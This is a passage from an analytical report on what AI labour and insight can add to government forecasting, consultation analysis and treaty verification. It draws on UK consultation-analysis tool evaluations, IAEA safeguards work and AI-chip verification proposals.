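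That last statement is true only while the probability stays at 0.3, and better information changes that probability. Suppose the rival's next budget has an equal chance of including or omitting money for inspections. The government will sign with probability 0.5 if the money is included and 0.1 if it is not, so the average is still 0.3. A forecaster who has read the budget scores 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, for an average of 0.17. Reading the budget therefore removes 0.04 of the error that looked irreducible, four times the improvement from correcting 0.4 to 0.3.

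This example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it doesn't clearly favour superhuman insight. Reading budgets is ordinary work, and a ministry with ten thousand competent analysts could read every budget in the world. Insight would help if the important fact were one nobody had thought to look for.

### How close humans are to the limit

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, so the current champion is unlikely to be the best possible. The group adds that earlier guesses about the limit would have been too low. An observer would have put it at professional pundits in 1980,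 at the individual "superforecasters" Tetlock identified, who consistently beat other forecasters, in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020.

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the limit is here, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. The AI Futures Project itself says there may not be much room left in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

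Scott Alexander, who helped write that reply, tried to estimate in Astral Codex Ten how much forecasts could still improve. He was answering Daniel Reeves, whose 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film takings. Alexander objects that sports leagues keep teams evenly matched so that games stay hard to predict. In Reeves's sports data, skilled forecasts improved on a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improved on that guess by 0.13. This implies average scores of about 0.21 and 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster could improve on the Metaculus professionals by more than 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error can be eliminated.

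Alexander uses three comparisons to estimate how far the best possible AI might exceed top human forecasters. The gap might be as large as the one between prediction markets and simple models, between an elite team and ordinary professionals, or between today's chess programs and human champions. He then imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. On average, the AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% under the three comparisons. He describes some of the calculations as napkin maths and says he relied on AI for part of it, so the figures only illustrate what a plausible gain might look like. Still, even Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%, expects an improvement of only 4 to 12 percentage points.

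Poor data may be a bigger obstacle to geopolitical forecasting than chaos. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*) calls the field "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases are comparable. These are problems for statistical models that need clean numerical data. A system that can read speeches and diplomatic reports may overcome some of them, so the weak record of older algorithms is a poor guide to what language models can do.

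### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the question more generally in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, and looking for whatever else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He names five possible limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, rules and habits that people are slow to change, and the laws of physics. He agrees with Barak and Edelman about complexity, since he expects even a very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can today.

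But he still thinks intelligence is very valuable. He expects it to get around most of these obstacles eventually, for example by designing experiments that need less data, and he suggests that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. His forecast does not separate insight from scale, because the AI he has in mind is cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and also runs as millions of fast copies. He is much less confident about politics, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expects it to favour health.

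Treaties are often limited by consent and time. If a government refuses to sign because its largest company would lose money, a better forecast of the refusal won't change the decision, but a cleverer proposal might, if it compensates the company in a way nobody had thought of. Additional insight probably helps more in designing agreements than in predicting whether governments will accept them, and most of the evidence for diminishing returns to insight comes from prediction.

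### What a small advantage can be worth

Even in prediction, a small gain in accuracy can matter when the stakes are large. Suppose a safeguard costs $35 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion if the other side cheats, so it is worth buying only if the chance of cheating exceeds 35%. If the true chance is 30% and an adviser says 40%, the government buys the safeguard and wastes $5 billion on average, though the error adds only 0.01 to the adviser's Brier score on average. For a pandemic that would cost ten times as much, with a safeguard priced to match, the waste is $50 billion. If the adviser had said 34%, the government would have correctly declined to buy the safeguard, and the error would have cost nothing.

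Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Gardner notes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than most people's can make billions on the stock market. A trader who is right 52% of the time on even bets has only a slight advantage on any single bet, but after a thousand equal bets she has about an 89% chance of being ahead. A finance ministry that trades bonds every day can benefit in this way, but a foreign ministry that signs one major treaty in a decade can't count on doing so.

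A slight advantage is enough to beat an opponent. According to Astral Codex Ten, when a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, its margin was so small that taking away one of its pawns would have restored the human lead. In the two-firm thought experiment, an AI chief executive who saw eleven months ahead might likewise beat a human who saw ten. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since a much stronger generation of programs appeared, presumably because the human added nothing. If the same happens in strategy, a human with AI advisers will eventually fall behind an AI acting alone. This argument is stronger for war or trade disputes than for the DNA talks, where the ministry needs the other governments to comply for years and would gain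 little by outwitting them once.

A comment under Barak and Edelman's essay raises a different objection, that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, while they would have to show that none exists. This is fair, since returns can be low on average but very high in a few cases. Another comment disputes that scientists have short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton planned a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before it was clear that the plan would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. Hamilton's insight paid off over decades, and other mathematicians could check the result. Barak and Edelman argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it, and that students can now learn quantum mechanics with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If so, a government could use many superhuman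 ideas without blindly trusting their source.

A strategist can also act to make the future easier to predict. A driver can correct her steering as she goes without knowing where every other car will be in ten minutes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers AI unlikely to break limits such as the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind them. In a treaty, this might mean a review every two years, a hotline for disputed DNA orders, or a rule that tightens inspections automatically when DNA machines become cheaper. With such clauses, the ministry would no longer have to know what a machine will cost in twenty years. Diplomats already write clauses like these, so the ministry could get much of this benefit from advisers of ordinary ability.

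## Reading, sorting and translating documents: evidence from government use

British government departments have begun to use AI to read replies to public consultations, in which a department publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. This use tests the case for scale fairly directly. According to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built one of the tools, Britain runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials usually read a sample of replies to list the common themes, then read every reply and record which themes it mentions.

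### How Consult works

The Incubator's tool, Consult, goes through the same two stages. *Consult*, a record published in May 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the steps. A language model first adds background to each consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. The model then labels each reply as for or against the proposal, sorts replies into batches by label, and proposes themes for each batch. Different batches produce near-duplicates, so the model merges similar themes and rewords them in neutral terms. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might end up with themes such as "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

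The officials in charge of the policy then add, edit or remove themes. Once they have approved the list, the model assigns every reply to any themes it mentions and gives a reason. The officials get a dashboard that shows how many replies mention each theme and lets them open the originals, and they can change any assignment they disagree with.

The officials correct the list of themes before the model assigns anything, because a gap in the list affects every later step. If no theme covers the closure of rural pharmacies, the model cannot record that concern, however many people raise it.

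None of this took an exceptional system. The version that DSIT describes ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no extra training.

### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

Consult's largest publicised job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales in 2025. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

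They can't have checked everything in 22 hours. In a later evaluation, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check one answer, and at that speed they could check about 4,200 answers in that time.

The headline number also combines different kinds of response. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns by pressure groups and only 1,769 through its own website, email or post. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, did not follow the Commission's questions, so it considered them separately. Many water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long documents, which policy experts read individually. The tool therefore sorted mostly survey answers from the public, while people read the submissions most likely to contain a new technical argument. This division of work is sensible, but the two hours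 cover only part of the reading.

To measure accuracy, the government used the F1 score, which compares the themes the tool gave a reply with those a reviewer gave it. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the two sets of themes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If a reviewer finds two themes in a reply, cost and safety, and the tool finds only cost, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67. A tool that assigned all ten themes on the list would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, giving an F1 of about 0.33. The evaluators score each reply and take the average.

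On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult scored 0.76 in an earlier trial on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

The press release also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, because this one gave Consult two chances to find a match. A third reviewer who agreed with each group 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time, if the two agreements were independent.

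Even these scores come from the team that built the tool, and they measure agreement rather than accuracy. If two officials both take a sarcastic reply at face value, they agree but are both wrong. The Incubator acknowledges that a reviewer's label is not guaranteed to be correct.

An earlier test came closer to measuring correctness. A senior policy adviser chose what they considered the right themes for 200 replies to each of three questions. DSIT reports that two other advisers matched those themes 70–73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult, but Consult finished in three minutes rather than six hours. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a reply, in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made none.

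### Reviewers who start from the tool's answers

In the Incubator for AI's most thorough evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of the answers, and Consult scored 0.816 against their choices. When two reviewers looked at the same answers, they chose identical themes 65% of the time and scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process at assigning themes.

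However, the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed only what they disagreed with, which gives the tool an advantage unrelated to its accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each change a random 27% of the answers and never make the same change. Each will match Consult 73% of the time, but they will match each other only where neither made a change, about 53% of the time. Consult would appear more reliable than either reviewer even if its themes were poor. The real reviewers agreed with each other more often than this, so they probably tended to correct the same answers, but the comparison still favours the tool.

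The two scores also come from different stages. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes after the reviewers had worked in pairs and before the larger round that produced Consult's score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better list of themes.

The Incubator published one comparison without this second problem, for replies sent through a campaign website. In the paired stage, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. So the tool did slightly worse than people on the same answers and themes, even with its head start. In the next stage, with one reviewer per answer, its score rose to 0.86. Better themes could explain the rise, but so could reviewers being more willing to accept what they saw.

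The evaluation's results on bias are more reassuring. Consult scored 0.819 on answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on answers from those who did not. The anchoring problem applies equally to both groups, so it probably did not hide a large difference.

### The transport department's blind test

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested a similar tool with and without this head start. Their Consultation Analysis Tool runs Google's Gemini models over the replies several times, in a different random order each time, and merges the themes they propose. Officials read a random sample of replies and correct the merged list. The models then vote on which themes each reply mentions, and the tool records only those with a majority.

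The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two kinds of test. In the blind design, people and the tool analysed the same replies independently. In the non-blind design, which used live consultations, officials started from the tool's output and changed what they thought was wrong.

| Measure | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human list of themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
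| F1 for assigning themes to replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement on whether a reply mentions a theme | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The raw agreement is high mainly because most replies do not mention most themes. If a list has 20 themes and a reply mentions one, a tool that assigned no themes would still be right about the other 19.

The tool did better on every measure when officials had seen its answers first, but anchoring probably accounts for only part of the difference. The two designs used mostly different consultations, and the Department had upgraded its models before some of the later consultations. One dataset, INTS, appears in both designs. The tool found about 75% of its themes on average across three blind questions and 84% across 19 non-blind ones, a gap of nine percentage points rather than fifteen.

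The blind scores also have problems because they depend on how well people did the original analysis, and the Department says that "ground truth is slippery" in this kind of work. Only half of the themes the tool proposed matched anything on the human lists. The rest may have included real themes that people had missed, themes too minor to list, and themes the tool invented. The Department did not separate these cases, and it used another language model to decide which themes matched.

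In the blind test of assigning themes, researchers had written the list for the tool. Francis and colleagues (2024), whose work the Department cites, instead had models assign themes that a model had written, and compared the results with a fully human analysis. The best F1 score was 0.45, because a theme missing from the list produces an error in every reply that mentions it. So people contribute a good deal by correcting the list, and the Department advises staff to spend their time on this and on interpreting the findings. Checking individual assignments is optional. Officials took about 160 minutes on average to review the themes for every 100 replies they read.

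The Department also hoped to use the model's confidence to identify doubtful assignments. This failed because the model's confidence was close to the maximum for every assignment tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong. To find errors, staff have to sample replies or read them all.

### Laws and translations

Many small errors are acceptable when sorting consultation replies. In the disability benefits evaluation, the reviewers' corrections moved common themes by an average of only half a place in the rankings. A single error can matter more in legal work, since a ministry that misses one exemption in a foreign statute may misunderstand the whole law.

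For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the European Union, covering risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. The work took four researchers, and twelve named outside experts helped to verify the findings for individual jurisdictions.

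A keyword search would have missed much of the relevant material. Only 22% of the provisions found are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Duties to report incidents often come from older rules written for other purposes, such as banking or product safety, and a reader has to understand what such a rule requires before they can tell whether it applies to an AI model. A language model is better suited to this than a search engine, but a score for sorting text by theme gives little indication of how often it would interpret the law correctly.

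Some claims are also harder to check than others. If an AI system says that a statute requires incident reports and cites the article, a lawyer can check it in a few minutes, but confirming that a country has no such requirement means searching its law again. Schwab and colleagues treated a confirmed absence as a finding. Their sample contains 80 combinations of jurisdiction and area, and their totals imply that at least 13 were empty. Absences can be among the most useful findings for a treaty negotiator, because they show where a new agreement would have nothing to build on.

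Suppose a system finds each relevant provision 90% of the time, and a country's law contains five of them. If its misses are independent, it will find all five only 59% of the time. Such a system would be very useful for research, but its results would be a poor basis for telling a minister that the law contains no other relevant provisions.

Translation has a similar problem. Suppose a ministry needs a 200-clause draft treaty in twelve languages, and an AI system changes the legal meaning of one clause in a hundred, perhaps by turning "shall" into "may". The 2,400 translated clauses will contain about 24 such errors. On average, only about one version in eight will have none, and nobody will know in advance which versions those are.

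A specialist therefore has to compare every clause with the original. If this takes ten minutes a clause, and translating from scratch takes thirty, the ministry needs 400 hours of specialist work instead of 1,200. Checking limits the saving to two-thirds, even if the machine produces the first draft in seconds. The ministry can skip the check and gain almost the full speed of the machine when it only needs a quick look at another government's proposal, but it shouldn't do so with a text it is about to sign.

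### What the time saved is worth

The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that Consult could save officials around 75,000 days of analysis a year across 500 consultations, worth £20 million in staff costs. That is about 150 days and £40,000 per consultation, or five people working for six weeks.

The saving is a projection, and probably a generous one. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives £20 million as the estimated cost of the whole process, so the projection seems to leave nothing for correcting themes or checking results. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. It is not accepting new ones and plans a wider release in 2027.

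The Department for Transport has a more modest estimate for its own tool, which it expects to save 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation (around 15,000 responses and a million words). People still have to design the survey, review the themes and write the report. The Department based its estimate on rough costs and staff experience, since it did not time two teams doing the same consultation with and without the tool.

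A saving in labour also does much less for the speed of government than the number of days suggests. Suppose a new regulation takes 18 months from first proposal to final text, and the analysis of responses takes three of them. If AI reduces the three months to nothing, the process takes 15 months, which is only 1.2 times as fast. In general, if a task takes up a fraction *f* of the process and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

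1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is one-sixth. A tool that does the analysis ten times faster shortens the process to 15.3 months, so a better tool could save only a few more days.

The water review shows the same limit. The Commission's call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and its summary of the responses is dated 21 July, almost thirteen weeks later. Two hours of sorting and 22 hours of checking took up very little of that time. The government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but doesn't say by how much.

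The gain is larger in a shorter process that is mostly reading. Google, which supplied the technology for the transport department's tool, says that manual analysis took several months, although the Department aims to publish its responses within 12 weeks. If analysis takes eight of the 12 weeks and AI reduces it to one, the Department can publish after five weeks, 2.4 times as fast.

A department could also use the three months saved to improve the policy. It could publish a revised proposal, consult the public again, and still finish within the original 18 months. DSIT expects cheaper analysis to make more consultations possible. A second round may be worth more than an earlier finish, though that depends on whether officials are willing to change the proposal afterwards.

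### The rare submission that matters

Suppose 10,000 people reply to a consultation on a new safety valve, and one engineer explains that the valve will fail in cold weather. The tool might correctly file her letter under "safety concerns", along with 3,000 others. Its F1 score on her letter would be perfect, but officials might never read it.

Evaluations that focus on common themes are poor at detecting this. When the Incubator tested whether corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as making a substantive point that no listed theme covered. The Incubator reasonably takes this as a sign that the list had no major gaps, but 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in the main round is about 3,200 answers, and the percentage doesn't measure how important they were.

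Random checks are unlikely to find the engineer either. If officials read 150 replies, they have about a 95% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 2% of all replies, but only a 1.5% chance of seeing her letter. The transport department's tool is meant to solve this by listing rare but important points, called "golden insights". In live use, the tool had found 90% of the points on the final lists that officials approved. But officials built those lists from the tool's suggestions and a sample of replies, so any rare point the tool missed would probably be missing from the lists too. The blind test covered only main themes.

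The Commission's solution of having experts read the long submissions individually works when officials can tell in advance who is likely to say something important. It would miss an important point from an engineer who filled in a campaign survey. An AI system could help by searching every reply for specific factual claims that contradict the department's evidence. This is a different task from sorting replies by theme and needs to be tested separately.

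Departments also face a legal question, and DSIT mentions concerns about how they can use AI while making sure that all responses are properly read and considered. The government nevertheless said in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response by hand. Reading every response may be more practical than this suggests. At 19 seconds each, checking 50,000 short answers would take about 264 hours, or seven weeks for one full-time official, though that pace would leave little time to think about each answer.

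### The same mistake in every document

A tool can make the same mistake thousands of times, while people's mistakes are scattered. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 replies call a new charge "a bit rich", meaning unfair, and the tool files all of them under household wealth. If ten analysts had shared the replies equally and one had misunderstood the phrase, only about 400 would have been misfiled.

The usual statistics would not reveal this. The transport department gives officials a margin of error for each theme, calculated from 1,000 random samples of the replies that the tool has already labelled. This shows how much the percentages would vary with a different set of respondents, but it cannot show that a label is wrong, because the samples reuse the same labels. Majority voting, like averaging forecasts, cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

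But a common error is relatively easy to find and fix. A random check of 100 replies would contain about four such errors, and once an official noticed them, she could change the instructions and run the tool again within hours. She would have to test the new version, since the Department found that small changes in wording affected the results. Correcting ten tired analysts who each made different mistakes would be much harder. For common themes, a tool with regular checks may well be safer than a team of people. Treaty monitors will have a harder time, because they are looking for rare violations and have to investigate every false alarm.

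### Submissions written by AI

Language models let a department read 50,000 replies, but they also let a lobby group write that many. Template letters are easy to recognise because they follow a single text, as all 970 responses from one campaign did in the water review. But a language model can give each invented citizen a different story and style, so that the replies look independent.

The reading could still be affordable, since sorting a million extra responses would cost about £4,800 at the rate reported for the water review. But the counts would be less reliable. One question in the water review asked people for their first priority, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained what they meant. The most common theme was nationalisation, at 19% (about 69 replies), followed by safe and clean water, at 16% (about 58). A dozen invented replies about safe and clean water could have reversed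 that order. Consult's F1 score would not have fallen, because it would have classified the invented replies correctly.

Officials can limit the damage by giving less weight to how many replies make a point. The transport department already reminds its staff that people choose whether to respond, so the share of replies that mention a theme is not the share of the public that holds the view. It prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The merit of an engineer's argument about cold weather and valves doesn't depend on how many replies repeat it, but officials who read only a sample could still miss it. If 100,000 invented replies arrive with her letter, the chance that a sample of 150 includes it falls from 1.5% to about 0.14%.

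## Monitoring treaties: what limits detection

A government that breaks a treaty wants to hide the evidence and can often keep it from reaching inspectors, whereas people who reply to a consultation want officials to read what they wrote.

Treaty verification has six steps. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors gain access to places where they can check this. The inspectors collect evidence, such as photographs, samples and customs records, and analysts compare it with the declarations. A person or committee then judges whether a discrepancy amounts to a breach, and other governments decide what to do about it. AI labour is most useful for the fourth step, comparing evidence with declarations.

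| Step | Where AI labour helps | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Finding gaps and contradictions | A legal duty to declare |
| Access | Choosing which sites to visit | The state's consent |
| Collection | Gathering public records and satellite images | Cameras, seals, samples and sensors |
| Analysis | Reviewing video and matching records | Evidence to analyse |
| Judgment of non-compliance | Preparing the file | A body whose verdict governments accept |
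| Response | Very little | Governments that are willing to act |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has decades of experience with these steps. In 2025, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, and it drew conclusions about 179 states, according to *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, a news report from Turkey's Yeni Şafak. That averages about ten days per facility, so cameras, seals and records have to cover the rest of the year.

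Sometimes the rules themselves prevent inspections. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which relaxes their obligations. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the original version suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that still use this version, and there were 13 of them in June 2025. Better software wouldn't help in those countries because it would have no data to analyze. Six other states amended or dropped the old version in the year to June 2025, which probably improved detection there more than any software could have.

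### Watching nuclear sites on video

Nuclear inspectors have the most operating experience with AI in video review. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras in 2021, and they run around the clock. At some facilities, inspectors need several working days to review one month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* notes that very few of the images matter. The usual software flags any change within a chosen part of the picture, so a worker walking past can trigger it as easily as a container of spent fuel.

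*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the IAEA developed to replace motion detection. It uses neural networks trained to recognise the casks that carry spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage at one type of reactor. The system flags each movement and fills in part of a report, and an inspector then interprets what happened. The paper describes its accuracy as "far superior" to that of motion detection. By June 2025, the IAEA had authorised this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that it saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure.

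The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that a tool for European Union inspectors cuts the number of events needing close review at a site from 700 in six months to 11, a 98% reduction. If each event takes five minutes, review time falls from 58 hours to about one. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but it gives no rate of missed events.

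That missing rate matters because an inspector who trusts the tool won't look closely at the other 689 events. If she rechecks 100 of them at random and finds nothing relevant, the tool could still have missed as many as 19. To be 95% sure that it had missed none, she would have to recheck about 655, which would take up most of the time saved. Inspectors can do this rechecking during testing and then rely on the result, as long as the camera and the activity at the site stay the same. An IAEA technical meeting on AI concluded that surveillance systems need to penalise missed events in particular, which usually means accepting more false alarms.

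These systems are very narrow. The European tool described in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, because facilities differ so much. It combines a general image-recognition model with a small classifier that answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a cask is in the doorway. The software chooses useful images for the inspector to label, so she doesn't have to label thousands.

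A more general system might avoid the need to train a model for every camera. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) applies general-purpose models to the same work, because the growing volume of surveillance data is straining the IAEA's resources. But experts at a 2025 workshop found that small, targeted systems are often more reliable than broad ones, and easier to understand, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. They also said that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance. Video review, at least, requires recognising a few objects dependably, which takes far less general ability than current AI models have.

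### When inspectors cannot get in

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but a bombing campaign began that day, and no inspector has ever seen the plant. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels, but that its exact location remains unconfirmed. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but not whether the plant contains nuclear material.

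By June 2026, the IAEA (2026) had gone almost a year without access to the sites that the attacks had hit. It had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material was, for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. AI could search years of satellite images for unusual traffic, which might help inspectors decide where to go first, but someone still has to enter the tunnel with an instrument to measure the uranium.

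The dispute also shows how much of the judgment is political. The IAEA (2026) had warned Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion of the material without declarations, reports and access. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable. A text from the IAEA Board of Governors (2026) cites the lack of access as a matter of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement. In September, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

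Treating a refusal of inspection as a breach is a sensible rule, since otherwise a state could escape detection by keeping inspectors out. But a refusal is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a state may refuse either to hide a bomb programme or because it fears inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose targets. More analysis of the existing evidence is unlikely to show which reason applies.

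The response has been weak so far. Yeni Şafak reports that when the Security Council met on the issue in October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, describes the United States, Britain, France and Germany still pressing Iran for access on 19 November. Everyone involved already knew the inspectors were shut out, so better detection would not have changed that part of the dispute.

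### Listening for nuclear tests

Collecting evidence of nuclear tests depends less on a state's consent, because the shock from an explosion crosses borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Computers pick out possible events from these data, and analysts correct the list. Machine learning is well suited to matching faint signals from distant stations to a single event, and better matching lets monitors detect smaller explosions.

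Even so, physical evidence limits what analysts can conclude. Seismic signals can distinguish an explosion from most earthquakes, but a large chemical explosion looks much like a small nuclear one. Radioactive xenon can show that the explosion was nuclear, but only if the rock doesn't trap all of it and the wind carries some to a station.

The treaty also provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. An AI system that located an explosion to within a few hundred metres would make the inspectors' search much shorter, but the inspection would still need those 30 votes.

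### Ten violations in a million records

When the evidence does reach inspectors, the difficulty is usually that violations are rare. Suppose the inspectors for the DNA treaty receive a million sales records a year, ten of which show violations. Their system detects 95% of violations, so it finds nine or ten. It also wrongly flags a small share of the innocent records. This share is called its false-positive rate.

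| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 12 |
| Work, at two hours per alarm | about 20,000 hours | about 220 hours |

The first system would keep about twelve officers busy all year, and they would investigate more than a thousand innocent buyers for each guilty one. They would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. With the second system, one officer could investigate a year's alarms in about six weeks. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only one more violation every two years and would not remove any false alarms.

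The inspectors could get most of a hundredfold improvement in ordinary ways, without a large step in intelligence. They might learn that hospitals place unusual orders before the influenza season and stop flagging those orders. Or they could check sales records and freight records separately and investigate only the orders that both checks flag. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of innocent orders. The detection rate would fall to about 90%, because a violation would have to trigger both checks.

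In practice, the mistakes will not be fully independent. A vaccine maker that buys odd sequences and ships them in refrigerated containers may look suspicious in both sets of records. Another AI system could then read the flagged buyers' files, as a junior officer would, and dismiss those with an obvious explanation. This is human-level analysis at scale, and people can check it by reviewing a sample of the dismissed files.

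Cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 100 therefore requires better accuracy on a narrow task, and none of these methods needs strategic insight. Insight could still help find kinds of violations that nobody had thought to look for. The 95% detection rate does not cover those, because the inspectors measured it on violations they already knew about.

False accusations also do diplomatic harm, beyond the hours they take up. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* considers a similar problem in systems that check public institutions for false claims. It suggests a right of rebuttal that lets the accused supply more data before anyone publishes the finding. Treaty inspectors could likewise ask for an explanation in private first. This would give a guilty state time to prepare a story, so inspectors might do it only when an innocent state could easily explain the alarm.

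### Checking what AI chips are doing

Agreements on AI itself would be harder to check, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. Nuclear inspectors often have a physical difference to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. AI has no comparable test that all experts accept for whether a model will cause harm.

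*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on large-scale use of computing power, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the state had described its declared work accurately and that no undeclared work was taking place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, any of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

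| Layer | How it works | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Chips that a hostile owner cannot tamper with |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Taps that both sides have vetted, and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, to check that declared work accounts for it | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
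| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Protection for staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Access to staff |
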